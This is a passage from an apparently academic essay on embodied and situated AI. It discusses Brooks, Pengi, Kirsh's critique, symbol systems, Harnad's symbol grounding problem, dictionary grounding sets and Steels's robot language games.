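Pengi would do the last two steps in the same way if the block had been there from the start. If the bee flies off or a better target turns up, the program does something else. A program following a stored plan would make the second kick because it was the next step, and would need extra machinery to detect that the step no longer made sense.

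But Agre says that he and Chapman foresaw this routine when they designed the circuit. So Brooks's complaint about classical AI, that the researcher does the hard part in advance, also applies to Pengi.

Matthew Ginsberg argued that such a design could not handle larger problems, because a system that assigns an action to every situation would need an impossibly large table. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ possible situations, so a hundred sensors give about 10³⁰. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that most differences between situations don't matter to the task, and that Pengi is not a table, because its markers carry information from one moment to the next.

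To prove the point, Chapman built Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks using others scattered around a table. Its central circuit has only 152 logic gates. His example has 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. If the block it needs is under a pile, it moves the pile to the table one block at a time without registering what the blocks are. The stack it is copying stays in view throughout and serves as a plan. Chapman admits that the visual system reads the simulation's data directly, so the program never has to interpret an image.

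He also accepts that Pengi works only in its one domain, does not improve with practice and cannot cope with some new situations. Agre adds that it has a body only in a limited sense, since it sits in front of a screen and nothing is ever behind it. (Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposes software environments such as operating systems and databases as test beds to complement robots.) Pengi is good evidence that a program can play a fast game without a world model when it can see the whole board, but it still uses representation, as Agre's own term shows.

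### Kirsh on concepts

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh 1991) is the most detailed objection, and it appeared in the same journal volume as *Intelligence Without Representation*. Kirsh notes that the messages in Brooks's robots vary with things in the world. If that is enough for representation, Brooks accepts representation too. Kirsh thinks the real disagreement is about concepts. A creature with the concept *red* can apply it to apples and to paint, and can consider whether something it has never seen might be red. To do this it needs internal states that combine, as a name combines with a predicate in a sentence. As Kirsh understands it, Brooks's challenge is that perhaps 97 per cent of human activity does not need such states.

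Kirsh concedes that people can do quite a lot without thinking ahead. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, each piece either fits or doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so a person can finish the puzzle by knowing which corners and edges to look at. But making tea for guests means having enough cups, water and biscuits, and arranging them on the tray so that they can be carried safely to the parlour. The relevant facts are spread out in space and time, and a person in the kitchen can't see them all at once.

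His specific arguments are about perception, learning and control:

- **Finding the way back.** A robot that uses the world as its memory may take a wrong turning and have to retrace its steps. It then approaches every landmark from the other side, so a stored view from the outward journey won't match. It needs a record that does not depend on where it was standing.
- **Grasping.** The right grip depends on an object's shape, surface and weight. A table listing a grip for each combination soon gets large: with 50 shapes, 10 surfaces and 10 weights, to take made-up numbers, it has 5,000 entries. A robot that estimates the centre of mass and finds good points to grip can work out an answer for a new object.
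- **Learning.** If a robot recognises a drinks can by a red streak and a shiny curve, its skill is no help with a coffee cup. To carry the skill over, it must describe both objects in more general terms.
- **Competing desires.** A simple robot can open the refrigerator and let its strongest drive choose. A household robot also has to weigh taste, diet and appearance, and may do best to skip breakfast because there will be a good lunch.
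- **Advice.** Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect a person on crutches and recognise the friend from further away. The news changes what they expect to see, although nothing in view has changed.

Brooks's side has some answers. Kirsh wrote the paper in 1987, before the MIT group had built Toto, a robot that made maps. Toto could expect a landmark before reaching it and choose a route to a place it could not sense, all without classical symbols. Neural networks have since weakened the argument about learning, because they can find general features in many examples without anyone writing down what cans and cups have in common. But a network that does this has formed intermediate representations, which Kirsh said such a system would need. Neural networks therefore support Brooks's case against handwritten descriptions, but also Kirsh's case for representation. Researchers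 have since looked for such intermediate representations inside language models.

Kirsh claims that concepts are either necessary for some tasks or reduce the computation those tasks require. His examples mostly support the second claim, because a large enough lookup table could handle any fixed set of objects and situations. But the reduction matters a great deal when the set is open-ended, as it is with advice, which can be about almost anything. Brooks's main counterargument was that reasoning takes too long for a creature that has to act. Kirsh admits that nobody can settle this without knowing how long a given creature takes to use its memory, but he notes that people choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds when they speak, so conceptual processing can evidently be fast.

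### Are the robots symbol systems after all?

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argued that Pengi and Brooks's robots do not count against the symbol system hypothesis because they are symbol systems themselves. They call Brooks's robots "orthodox symbol systems". They define symbols as patterns that a system can compare and that designate something. On their account, perception encodes stimuli as symbols, and motor processes decode other symbols into movement. In Brooks's robot Allen, for example, sonar readings become numbers, the numbers determine a force, and the force determines a command to the motors.

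They also show that an undoubtedly symbolic program can work by looking. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes. The player must move the pile from peg A to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A classical program can solve it from a stored list of goals without looking at the pegs, but if someone moves a disk, the program goes wrong and cannot recover. Vera and Simon describe a second program that looks again before every move. With three disks it goes like this:

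1. The largest disk not yet on C is the large one, and the middle disk is on top of it. The program sets itself the goal of moving the middle disk to B.
2. The small disk is on top of the middle one, so the goal changes to moving the small disk to C. That is possible, and the program does it.
3. The program looks again. The middle disk is still in the way but can now go to B.
4. The small disk on C is now the only obstacle. It goes to B, on top of the middle disk, and the large disk goes to C.
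5. The same procedure moves the other two disks to C in three more moves, which makes seven in all.

This program needs no stored plan and no model of the pegs, and it can continue from any position. So a program can use symbols without planning ahead. Beginners often solve the puzzle in roughly this way, but Vera and Simon report that with practice they tend to start planning how to move whole piles. The Dreyfus brothers had described skill as developing in the opposite direction, from explicit rules towards intuition.

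Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected that Vera and Simon's definition explains very little because it lumps together "vending machines, conventional expert systems", cats and people. Clancey separates two kinds of representation. A first-person representation is something the agent perceives and interprets, such as a sketch or a written plan. A third-person representation is a correspondence that a scientist finds between something inside the agent and something else. For example, DNA is a code to a biologist, but the animal that carries it does not read it. By this standard, a number in one of Allen's registers is only a third-person representation, because Brooks interprets it as a distance but Allen does not interpret it.

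Clancey accepts that symbolic models can describe behaviour usefully and can control a robot in a stable environment, but he denies that the brain works by storing and retrieving such descriptions. He proposes instead that groups of neurons organise themselves afresh during each activity. This proposal is much more speculative than his criticism, and he presents it as a set of simplified hypotheses. His distinction also has the awkward consequence that when a person turns left out of habit, without calling any map to mind, the stored trace behind the habit is not a representation to that person, even though it explains the turn.

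Agre addressed the same argument in his 1988 thesis. When people asked whether Pengi's circuit was really a plan, he answered that one could call it that by using the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". They also asked whether the image on Pengi's simulated retina was a world model. He replied that it records only light intensities, identifies no objects, and depends on where the viewer is.

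Vera and Simon are right that Brooks's robots process information about the world through internal states. But Newell and Simon's 1976 definition also required a symbol system to combine symbols into larger expressions and to create, copy and modify those expressions. The machines inside Brooks's robots pass each other small numbers whose meaning depends on the wiring, and he says that classical data structures are very hard to build out of them. Allen's total force represents something, but it barely counts as an expression in this sense. If every machine that converts sensor readings into movement were a symbol system, no robot could be a counterexample to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which they presented as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

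### What is absent or hard to detect

In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described two kinds of task that create a need for representation, which they called "representation-hungry". The first kind involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as next year's holiday. The second involves things that are present but share no physical feature. Someone rescuing the valuables from a burning house might take a ring, a passport and a painting, and no simple detector would pick out just those three. Clark and Toribio granted that Brooks's robots did well without rich representations, but thought this was because the robots' tasks involved things that were present and easy to detect.

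One reply is that absent things often leave traces. Herbert's controller used the robot's closed fingers as a sign that it had already found a can. People constantly rely on such traces too, for instance when they put a letter beside the front door to remind themselves to post it. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) argue that the study of an agent's environment should include the conventions that agents maintain in it, because these simplify the computation needed to act.

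The method fails when the trace is missing. The psychologist Jill Larkin studied people doing tasks in which they could mostly see what to do next, including making coffee. Vera and Simon report that 70 of 100 coffee-making errors happened because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. The kitchen contained every detail, in line with Brooks's slogan, but the person could not see the one that mattered. Vera and Simon also report that a chimpanzee carried by a person to hidden food in a familiar area later takes the most direct way back, whatever route the person took. An animal that could only respond to its present surroundings or repeat the original route could not do this.

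### Toto's map

Toto is a good test case because Brooks presented it as a success for his method, although it did something that seems to require a representation. Brooks explains that activation spread from the chosen destination through the network of landmark nodes, adding up the estimated length of the path as it went. If the destination is 10 metres from the robot through a corridor and 12 metres through a cluttered room, the node for the robot's current position receives both totals and selects the corridor.

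Whether this is a representation depends on which of the meanings in the dispute one applies. Allen's sonar map and Shakey's logical model are useful comparisons:

| Test | Allen's sonar map | Toto's map | Shakey's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with something in the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stands for places beyond the sensors' range | No | Yes | Yes |
| A central program reads and updates it | No | No | Yes |
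| Its parts combine into new statements | No | No | Yes |

The nodes in Toto's map continue to stand for places when the robot is somewhere else, and it uses them to get there. They can also be wrong, if someone blocks a corridor after Toto has mapped it. It is hard to deny that the nodes are representations, and Brooks does not. He says that such systems can make predictions and plans and can have goals, provided that none of these is central, symbolic or open to manipulation by another program. But an activated destination node is a fairly explicit goal, so Toto counts somewhat against his claim that robots do not need explicit goals.

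Toto can find routes with its map because Matarić built route-finding into the map's nodes, but it cannot use the map for anything else. No part of the program can count the corridors or work out which places would be cut off if a certain door were locked. Toto therefore disproves the idea that planning a route requires a central symbolic model, but it does not refute Kirsh's argument about general-purpose concepts.

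### How practice turned out

Around 1990 several groups put a classical planner on top of reactive layers. The lower layers dealt with obstacles immediately, and the planner decided where to go. Brooks thought this only postponed the problems of the reasoning system. Chapman thought such hybrids "combine the worst features of both approaches", because planning took too much computation and reactive systems could not account for events far enough ahead.

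Roboticists built working robots that combined fast reactions with planning. In Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicle, which Vera and Simon describe, a neural network learned to follow roads by matching camera images to the way a person drove. An obstacle detector could override everything else. The network could not determine which turning led to the destination, so the vehicle also had a map and a planner, which took over when the vehicle had to choose a route. A common robot design of the 1990s had three layers: fast controllers at the bottom, a planner at the top, and between them a program that switched controllers on and off and handled failures. Shakey, an earlier robot, also had reflexes beneath its planner, but its perception was far slower.

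Mapping also improved once robots began to track how uncertain their maps were. In simultaneous localisation and mapping, a robot estimates its own position and those of the landmarks around it, records how uncertain each estimate is, and corrects the estimates with new readings. Suppose a robot estimates from its wheel rotations that it is 5.0 metres from a wall, while its sonar measures 5.4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate is halfway between, at 5.2 metres, and its standard deviation falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35 metres. The robot senses the world continually, as Brooks wanted, but uses the readings to keep a model accurate. Brooks was right that a model goes stale if it isn't updated, but this turned out to be a reason for updating it often rather than for doing without one.

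The Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by a company that Brooks co-founded, went through the same change. The first version, released in 2002, had no map of the room. It moved in spirals, followed walls and bounced off furniture. It was cheap and cleaned well enough to sell. In 2015 the company added a model that used a camera to build a map, so it could clean in orderly rows and, after recharging, resume where it had left off. The map helps because a robot cannot easily sense which parts of a floor it has already covered.

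Driverless cars in 2026 rely on internal models to different degrees. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, maps the streets in detail before it opens a service. Its cars compare their sensor readings with the map to find their position, track nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and predict their movements. Neural networks do much of this work, but the result is still a shared model of the scene, which the car uses to plan its path. Tesla trains a large network to convert camera images into driving commands without such detailed maps, although its cars still need an ordinary road map to choose a route.

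Tesla's method is closer to what Brooks asked for, since no engineer has to specify in advance every feature of the road that matters. But it does not show that driving needs no representation. When a cyclist disappears behind a parked van, a safe car has to allow for the cyclist to come out on the other side. To do that, it needs an internal record of the cyclist for the second or two that the cyclist is out of sight.

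## The symbol grounding problem

If a driverless car keeps a record of a cyclist who has just gone out of view, the record is about that particular cyclist because the car's sensors detected the cyclist a moment earlier. Most symbols in classical programs have no such connection to what they represent. If a programmer types in a statement about a horse, the symbol HORSE stands for horses because people read it that way, and the program would run just as well with G0047 in its place. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, named the problem of how a program's symbols could mean something to the program itself, and proposed an answer.

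### What counts as a symbol system

Harnad takes his definition from Newell, from the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, and from the mathematicians who founded the theory of computation. A symbol system meets eight conditions:

1. It contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or electrical events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
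3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules depend only on the shapes of the tokens, not on their meaning.
5. The rules combine and recombine tokens.
6. Some tokens are primitive, with no smaller tokens inside them.
7. Others are composite strings.
8. People can systematically interpret the whole system, and every part of it, as being about something.

A thermostat fails this test. One can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no tokens that spell out the rule. Brooks's robots fail for much the same reason. Harnad also excludes neural networks, because their internal patterns don't combine according to a formal grammar.

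Newell and Simon's definition required a working link between an expression and the object it designates. Harnad's eighth condition is less strict, because it requires only that somebody's interpretation fits. His problem therefore arises for systems that people can interpret but that lack such a link, including most classical programs.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published the best-known argument that a computer doesn't understand its symbols just because people outside can interpret them. He imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows an English rule book to choose which characters to pass back, based only on the characters' shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle is doing everything a computer running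 the same program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. He concludes that the computer wouldn't either.

The usual objection is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and notes, of which Searle is only one part. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, work outdoors, and still understand nothing. His reply isn't quite conclusive, because a process running inside a person might have properties that the person is unaware of. But Searle's argument makes it hard to treat good answers alone as proof of understanding.

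Harnad accepts Searle's conclusion. Like the words in a book, the symbols in such a program have meaning only because people interpret them. He gives two versions of his own illustration, a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese.

In the difficult version, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. The task may not be hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in somewhat similar circumstances. But those scholars already knew a language and a good deal about the world, and they could count how often words occurred and guess what people would have written about.

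In the version that Harnad considers impossible, the person has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary. The person has no other language to translate into, so looking up one string of characters only leads to another, without end. He thinks this is closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

In a footnote, he adds that the whole of Chinese literature, together with every Chinese computer program, would help no more than the dictionary. He gives no separate argument for this claim, which is less obvious than the one about the dictionary. A library contains far more patterns than a dictionary, and codebreakers work from patterns, although they also use their knowledge of the world.

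In another footnote, Harnad limited the problem to models of the mind. If symbol systems can produce all the performance that an AI engineer wants, as in an automated dictionary, he saw no reason to demand that their symbols mean anything to them. He suggested, however, that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. He thought the frame problem was a symptom of ungrounded symbols: a program might describe a scene correctly but fail to infer that a telephone stays where it is when the caller hangs up and leaves. He expected such errors to keep appearing however many statements programmers added. This prediction is about behaviour, so it could be shown to be wrong, unlike his claim about meaning.

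### From sensory images to "zebra"

Fodor's answer was that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad replies that finding the right way is most of the problem. A reasoning program with a camera plugged into it still has to pick out the horses. He therefore starts from the senses and builds upwards:

1. **Iconic representations.** A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system keeps an internal copy that preserves the shape. By laying one copy over another and measuring the mismatch, it can tell how alike two animals look. It can do this without knowing what either of them is.
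2. **Categorical representations.** Copies are no use for identifying a horse, because there are endlessly many of them and they shade into those of mules and donkeys. The system has to filter them down to the features that reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with horses. Some of these filters may be innate, but it must learn most of them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them from corrections to its guesses at the names.
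3. **Names.** The system attaches an arbitrary token, "horse", to the output of the filter. A causal chain now links the token to horses, whether or not anyone interprets it. At this stage it is only a label, though, and the system cannot yet use it to state anything.
4. **Composition.** The system combines names into descriptions of further categories. Once it has "horse" and "stripes", it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes".

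Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight if told only that it is a striped horse. The word "zebra" is connected to the world through the words that define it. Harnad thinks all other words can get their meaning in the same way, given a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

One objection is that the common features may not exist. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nothing is common to everything people call a game. Harnad answers that people reliably sort the things they see, so the images must contain something that makes this possible, and that nobody had yet looked for it with a good learning method. "Game" may be a more abstract category that people build up from others. Neural networks now recognise thousands of kinds of object in photographs, which supports his answer for visible categories, although they often rely on statistical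 tendencies rather than features that every member shares.

Harnad's scheme has more trouble with an example he borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might first apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal, then discover that fool's gold looks the same and that they need better features to tell the two apart. Harnad uses this to show that a system can revise its filters, and he says that "gold" would have been the right word for what people were after all along. But if the word referred to gold even while everybody's filters let in fool's gold, something other than the filter must settle what the word refers to. His scheme explains how a system recognises things, but perhaps not fully how its words come to refer to them.

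### Typed conversation and the robot's test

Turing's test is a typed conversation, with only symbols going in and out, so Harnad proposed a harder one, the Total Turing Test, which also requires a machine to match what people can do with the objects they talk about. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he calls the verbal test T2 and the robotic one T3. To pass T2, a machine might have to explain how to tell whether a pear is ripe. To pass T3, it would also have to pick the ripe pears out of a bowl, and do everything else people can do with objects.

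In the 1990 paper, Harnad left movement aside and assumed that his account of the senses would also apply to it. In the 2025 piece, he treats action as essential. He holds that having a category means being able to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, and that a learner acquires this ability through trial, error and correction. By this standard, he classes language models as T2 systems without any grounding.

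T3 is a strange test of grounding because it demands the full range of human abilities. A robot that could recognise, handle and describe fifty kinds of fruit and nothing else would fail, although by Harnad's own four steps its word "pear" would be properly connected to pears. Harnad also accepts that a machine might pass T3 and still have no subjective experience of meaning, but he thinks nobody could ever have better evidence of that experience than its passing T3.

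### How many words a learner needs

If "zebra" can inherit its meaning from "horse" and "stripes", most of a vocabulary might be learnable from definitions, but some words must be known first. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2008) worked out exactly which sets of starting words are enough. They drew a dictionary as a graph, with a point for each word and an arrow from every word in a definition to the word it defines. A set of words is a *grounding set* if somebody who knows those words could learn all the others by looking them up in a suitable order.

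They prove that a set has this property exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of arrows. If the learner knows no word on some circle, one of its words would have to be learned first. But that word's definition includes the previous word on the circle, which the learner would have had to know even earlier, so this is impossible. If the learner knows a word on every circle and some words are still unknown, at least one of them must have a definition that contains only known words. Otherwise every unknown word would have an unknown word in its definition, and following these back through a finite dictionary would eventually trace out a circle of unknown words. The learner looks up the word with the fully known definition, and the same argument applies to the rest.

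Take a dictionary of five words, leaving out "not" and "or":

- **Big:** not small.
- **Small:** not big.
- **Horse:** big animal.
- **Dog:** small animal.
- **Animal:** horse or dog.

Someone who has learned none of these words from the world cannot learn them from their definitions. Someone who has learned "animal" and "big" can look up "small", then "horse" and "dog". One word would not be enough, because "big" and "small" are defined in terms of each other, and so are "animal" and "horse". "Animal" and "small" would also work, but "horse" and "big" would not, because "dog" and "animal" would still depend on each other.

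The example also shows that definitions can leave out important details, since an elephant fits this dictionary's definition of a horse. Real definitions are much better, but Blondin Massé and colleagues acknowledge that even these seldom give the exact conditions for a word to apply.

For a real dictionary, finding the smallest grounding set is very hard. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in all cases. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, first deleted every word that no definition uses, and repeated this until no more words could go. They call what remains the kernel. They then used optimisation software to search it for the smallest set that breaks every circle:

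| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The figures for Cambridge and Longman, two dictionaries for learners of English, are true minimums. For the two larger dictionaries, the search got close to the minimum after several days of computing. The set makes up between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the words in each dictionary, and each dictionary has a vast number of different sets that are equally small. The compilers of the learners' dictionaries were supposed to define everything with about 2,000 common words. They did not keep to this limit, but a learner could manage with far fewer than 2,000.

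The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech and treated a definition as an unordered collection of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. If a definition used "bank" for the side of a river, their graph could link it to the financial kind. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to separate the meanings by having a program translate the definitions in eight dictionaries into a notation with numbered word senses. The translation lost many definitions, and they still kept only one sense where labels collided. The resulting kernels were larger than those from the ordinary method, so the real grounding sets may be larger too, but they left extracting those sets as a further step.

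In 2008 the group guessed that the words in these sets would be more concrete than others and that people would learn them earlier. The group was right about age, though the differences are modest, but only partly right about concreteness. Between 65 and 90 per cent of the kernel is a tightly connected core, in which nearly every word helps to define every other. Core words are no more concrete on average than the rest of the dictionary, and they supply at least half of the words in each of the smallest sets. Goulet and colleagues found that in their new graphs the words became more abstract as they stripped the dictionary down.

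This is awkward for Harnad, whose four steps work best for things with a visible shape. His colleagues answer that people can point to examples of misfortune as well as of horses. That is true, but seeing what the examples of misfortune have in common takes a lot of understanding of people, and a filter that works on retinal images would not help much.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to learn words through a mix of experience and explanation throughout life. They consider it almost certainly false that children learn a few hundred words by experience and then read the dictionary. But the graphs do show that a learner, human or machine, doesn't need direct experience of most of the things it has words for.

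### The room inside the robot

Searle had already considered the idea of giving the computer a body. Some of his critics suggested putting it inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have real connections to objects, a proposal known as the robot reply. Searle answered that this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also asked readers to imagine him inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand what any of them mean.

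Harnad can agree with all this about a symbol program with a camera attached. But the icons and filters in his own design are not symbols, so a man shuffling symbols would not be doing everything the robot does.

How much this helps depends on the hardware. A digital camera outputs numbers, and a neural network on a computer does arithmetic with them, which Searle could in principle do with pencil and paper. Harnad admits in a footnote that if simulated networks can do whatever real ones can, a neural network is just a special kind of symbolic program. Searle could then do everything the machine does except the work of the lens and the motors. It would be odd if adding a lens turned a machine that understands nothing into one that understands Chinese. So either grounding is not sufficient for understanding, or the man's failure to understand Chinese is little evidence about whether the machine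 as a whole understands it. The first possibility is consistent with Harnad's remark that even T3 guarantees nothing about subjective meaning.

Searle held that the power of mental states to be about things is a biological phenomenon, as dependent on biochemistry as lactation is. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, objects that Searle is looking for an explanation in the material when it lies in the organisation. His analogy is money. Nobody explains money by the chemistry of coins, and the economy kept going when the euro replaced the franc and the mark. This is a fair description of money, but it doesn't decide whether understanding also depends on organisation or, like lactation, on biochemistry, which is what the two sides disagree about.

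### Meaning supplied by the designer

Another objection is that the designer may have supplied the meaning. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposals from the fifteen years after Harnad's paper and rejected all of them for this reason. Under their test, the *zero semantical commitment condition*, a machine may start with sensors, motors, computing power and learning procedures, but it may not have meanings built in or receive them from anyone who already has them.

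To apply this to Harnad, they imagine a robot with a camera that has to form the category "quadruped animal". If it learns from labelled examples, whoever chose and labelled them has already decided what belongs together. If it looks for groupings without labels, somebody still built in a bias towards some features over others, and somebody must check whether the groupings make sense. They conclude that in both cases the meaning comes from outside the robot.

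The point about labels is good, since Harnad's network does learn from corrections. The point about checking is much weaker, because inspecting the robot's groupings shows whether they match human ones but does not change them.

Taddeo and Floridi raise a more specific difficulty when they discuss Kismet, a robot head built at MIT. A trainer showed Kismet a green object and said "green", then hid the object until the robot asked for it with a similar sound. They say this hardly differs from uploading a table of words and objects. They also argue that Kismet, which was designed to work without representations, would use "green" as a name for that one object, much as a family might call its black dog Blackie. If they are right about the design, this is a real failure, and showing the robot other green things would test for it.

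The general condition is harder to defend. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no solution could satisfy it, including the one Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. Children don't satisfy it either, since they are born with a readiness for language and learn words from people who already use them. Taddeo and Floridi allow this for children and forbid it only for machines, because they take the puzzle to be how a machine could start to have meanings at all.

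Requiring a machine to acquire its categories without outside help addresses where meaning comes from, which is a separate question from whether the machine's symbols have any. Suppose a robot met this requirement by learning about horses entirely by itself, and an engineer then copied its memory into a new robot of the same build. The copy would break the rule because it received its categories from outside, yet it would recognise horses and talk about them just as well as the original. Saying that "horse" means something to the original and nothing to the copy would make meaning depend on a difference that never shows up in anything the robots do.

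### Robots that made up their own words

Luc Steels, who ran AI laboratories in Brussels and Paris, took the worry about designers seriously and tried to remove them from the process as far as he could. He thought Shakey had already connected symbols to the world in the early 1970s, since it could find an object named in a typed command. However, its programmers had worked out all the connections. Machines that learn words from labelled examples were an improvement, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words.

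His alternative was to let robots invent a language by playing games with each other. In the colour guessing game, the players begin with no colour categories and no words. A round goes like this:

1. Two robots look at a table with several colour samples on it. One of them, chosen at random, is the speaker and picks a sample.
2. The speaker looks for a category that covers its sample and none of the others. If it has none, it creates one centred on the colour it has picked.
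3. It says its word for that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer points to the sample that best fits its own category for the word. If it doesn't know the word, it uses the feedback at the end of the round to guess what the speaker meant.
5. If the hearer pointed to the right sample, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used.

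For example, colours might lie on a scale from 0 to 100, with samples at 20, 30 and 80. A speaker that has picked 20 and whose only category runs from 10 to 40 cannot single it out, because 30 also falls in that category, so the speaker needs a narrower one. A hearer pointing at one of the three samples at random would be right a third of the time.

In a population of 20 players, who could take turns in the same robot bodies, success rose to nearly 100 per cent. A word that worked slightly more often than its rivals got used more, which made it work better still, until everyone had settled on it. The players' colour categories also became more alike. Players who only had to tell colours apart, without talking, also succeeded, but their categories varied much more from one player to the next. So talking shaped how the players divided up the colours as well as what they called them.

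Based on this, Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. No person had supplied the words or categories, and the players' success in pointing to the right sample was an objective measure of whether the words worked.

The experiment shows that people need not provide a vocabulary, but they did provide the game, including the turns, the pointing, the shared goal and the fact that colour was what mattered. Taddeo and Floridi had already rejected a similar guessing game by Paul Vogt, arguing that it explains how robots come to share meanings but assumes that each robot already has some. This seems too harsh on Steels, whose robots form their own categories in response to a task. It would be fairer to say that he chose the task that made colours worth distinguishing, a role that evolution presumably played for animals that eat fruit.

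A more serious limitation is that "wabado", a label for a colour, reaches only the third of Harnad's four steps. Steels reports other experiments in which robots developed words for left and right and some grammar, but Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, says the step from labels to relations among symbols needs the most research. Steels also sets aside words like "serendipity", which he thinks nobody will ever ground through perception. This is a large omission, because the dictionary graphs suggest that some fairly abstract words have to be among the first a learner acquires.

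When Steels presented the work, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro asked what the robots' bodies contributed, since people could play the same game sitting round a table. Steels answered that the players need eyes and some way to point, and that the words for left and right arose because robots stand in different places. The theory therefore requires only a fairly simple body for colour words.

### Two senses of grounding

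Brooks also wrote about grounding in 1990, but in a different sense. His physical grounding hypothesis is about how to build an intelligent system, and it leaves little need for symbols. Harnad keeps the symbols and asks about their referential grounding, the connection that makes a word or an internal state about a particular thing.

Genghis, the six-legged walker, is grounded in Brooks's sense, but it has no symbols that could be grounded in Harnad's. It can follow a person, but it has no name for people and no way to combine names into descriptions. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that Brooks only postponed the symbol grounding problem, because it returns as soon as a robot needs even a simple language. Steels similarly argues in *Intelligence with Representation* that robots may not need symbolic representations for much of their sensing and moving, but do need them for higher levels of cognition.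 The two kinds of grounding can coexist. Steels's robots walked, tracked and avoided obstacles using behaviour-based programs of the type Brooks had pioneered, and with these abilities in place, they invented their own words.

In *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*, published in a book that Steels and Brooks edited, Harnad (1995) wrote that if a robot could do everything people can do, including hold a conversation, everyone should accept that it has a mind, even if it turned out to contain no symbols. Brooks could have agreed, but the two would have disagreed about a machine that fell short of this because it could not talk. Brooks could consider it a good start on intelligence, while Harnad would think it had no words to ground.

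Different evidence would also count against Brooks's and Harnad's claims. Brooks's claim was about what it takes to produce intelligent behaviour, so a program that reasoned as well as people do without ever having had sensors would be strong evidence against it. Harnad had said that his problem did not apply to AI in general. He could accept such a program's results and still say that its symbols meant nothing to it, and further success with symbols alone would not oblige him to change his mind.

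## What embodiment means and whether minds need bodies

Brooks and Harnad both wanted machines to have contact with the world, but contact doesn't obviously require a body. A program can take in new information and act on it without wheels or a camera. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks separated two properties that people often confuse. A system is *situated* if it deals with its current environment instead of an abstract description, and that environment directly influences what it does. A system is *embodied* if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses.

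Brooks uses two examples to show that a system can be situated without being embodied, or embodied without being situated. An airline reservation system is situated because it handles thousands of requests a second and its answers change as its database changes. But it isn't embodied, because it only sends and receives messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of the time was embodied because it had a physical arm and had to correct for gravity. But it wasn't situated, because it went through a fixed series of movements without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it. If someone had hung a car door upside down, the robot would have made the same movements and sprayed paint where there was no door.

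Experts don't always agree on what counts as embodied. *Embodied AI as Science* describes a discussion in which one speaker argued that mathematical thinking is embodied because it is based on bodily experience, and another argued that an air traffic controller's work is situated but not embodied. Both could be right, because the first was talking about where concepts come from and the second about the body's role in doing the work.

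One of the two reasons Brooks gives in *Intelligence Without Reason* for insisting on a body is practical. He worries, as he had in 1985, that simulations are too clean. He adds that with a real robot, problems that had seemed to need symbolic reasoning tend not to arise, while perception and movement turn out to be major obstacles. He admits that a researcher can still cheat by simplifying the room.

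The other reason is about meaning. If a program defines every symbol with more symbols, the definitions never end, as in Harnad's Chinese dictionary. Brooks answers that "the world grounds regress", because the chain of definitions stops at something the system perceives or does. This is a good reason to want a link to the world, but it's less clear that the link has to be a body. The airline system is in direct contact with bookings, because a booking is just an entry in its database, but it has no such contact with aeroplanes or passengers.

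### Four theses

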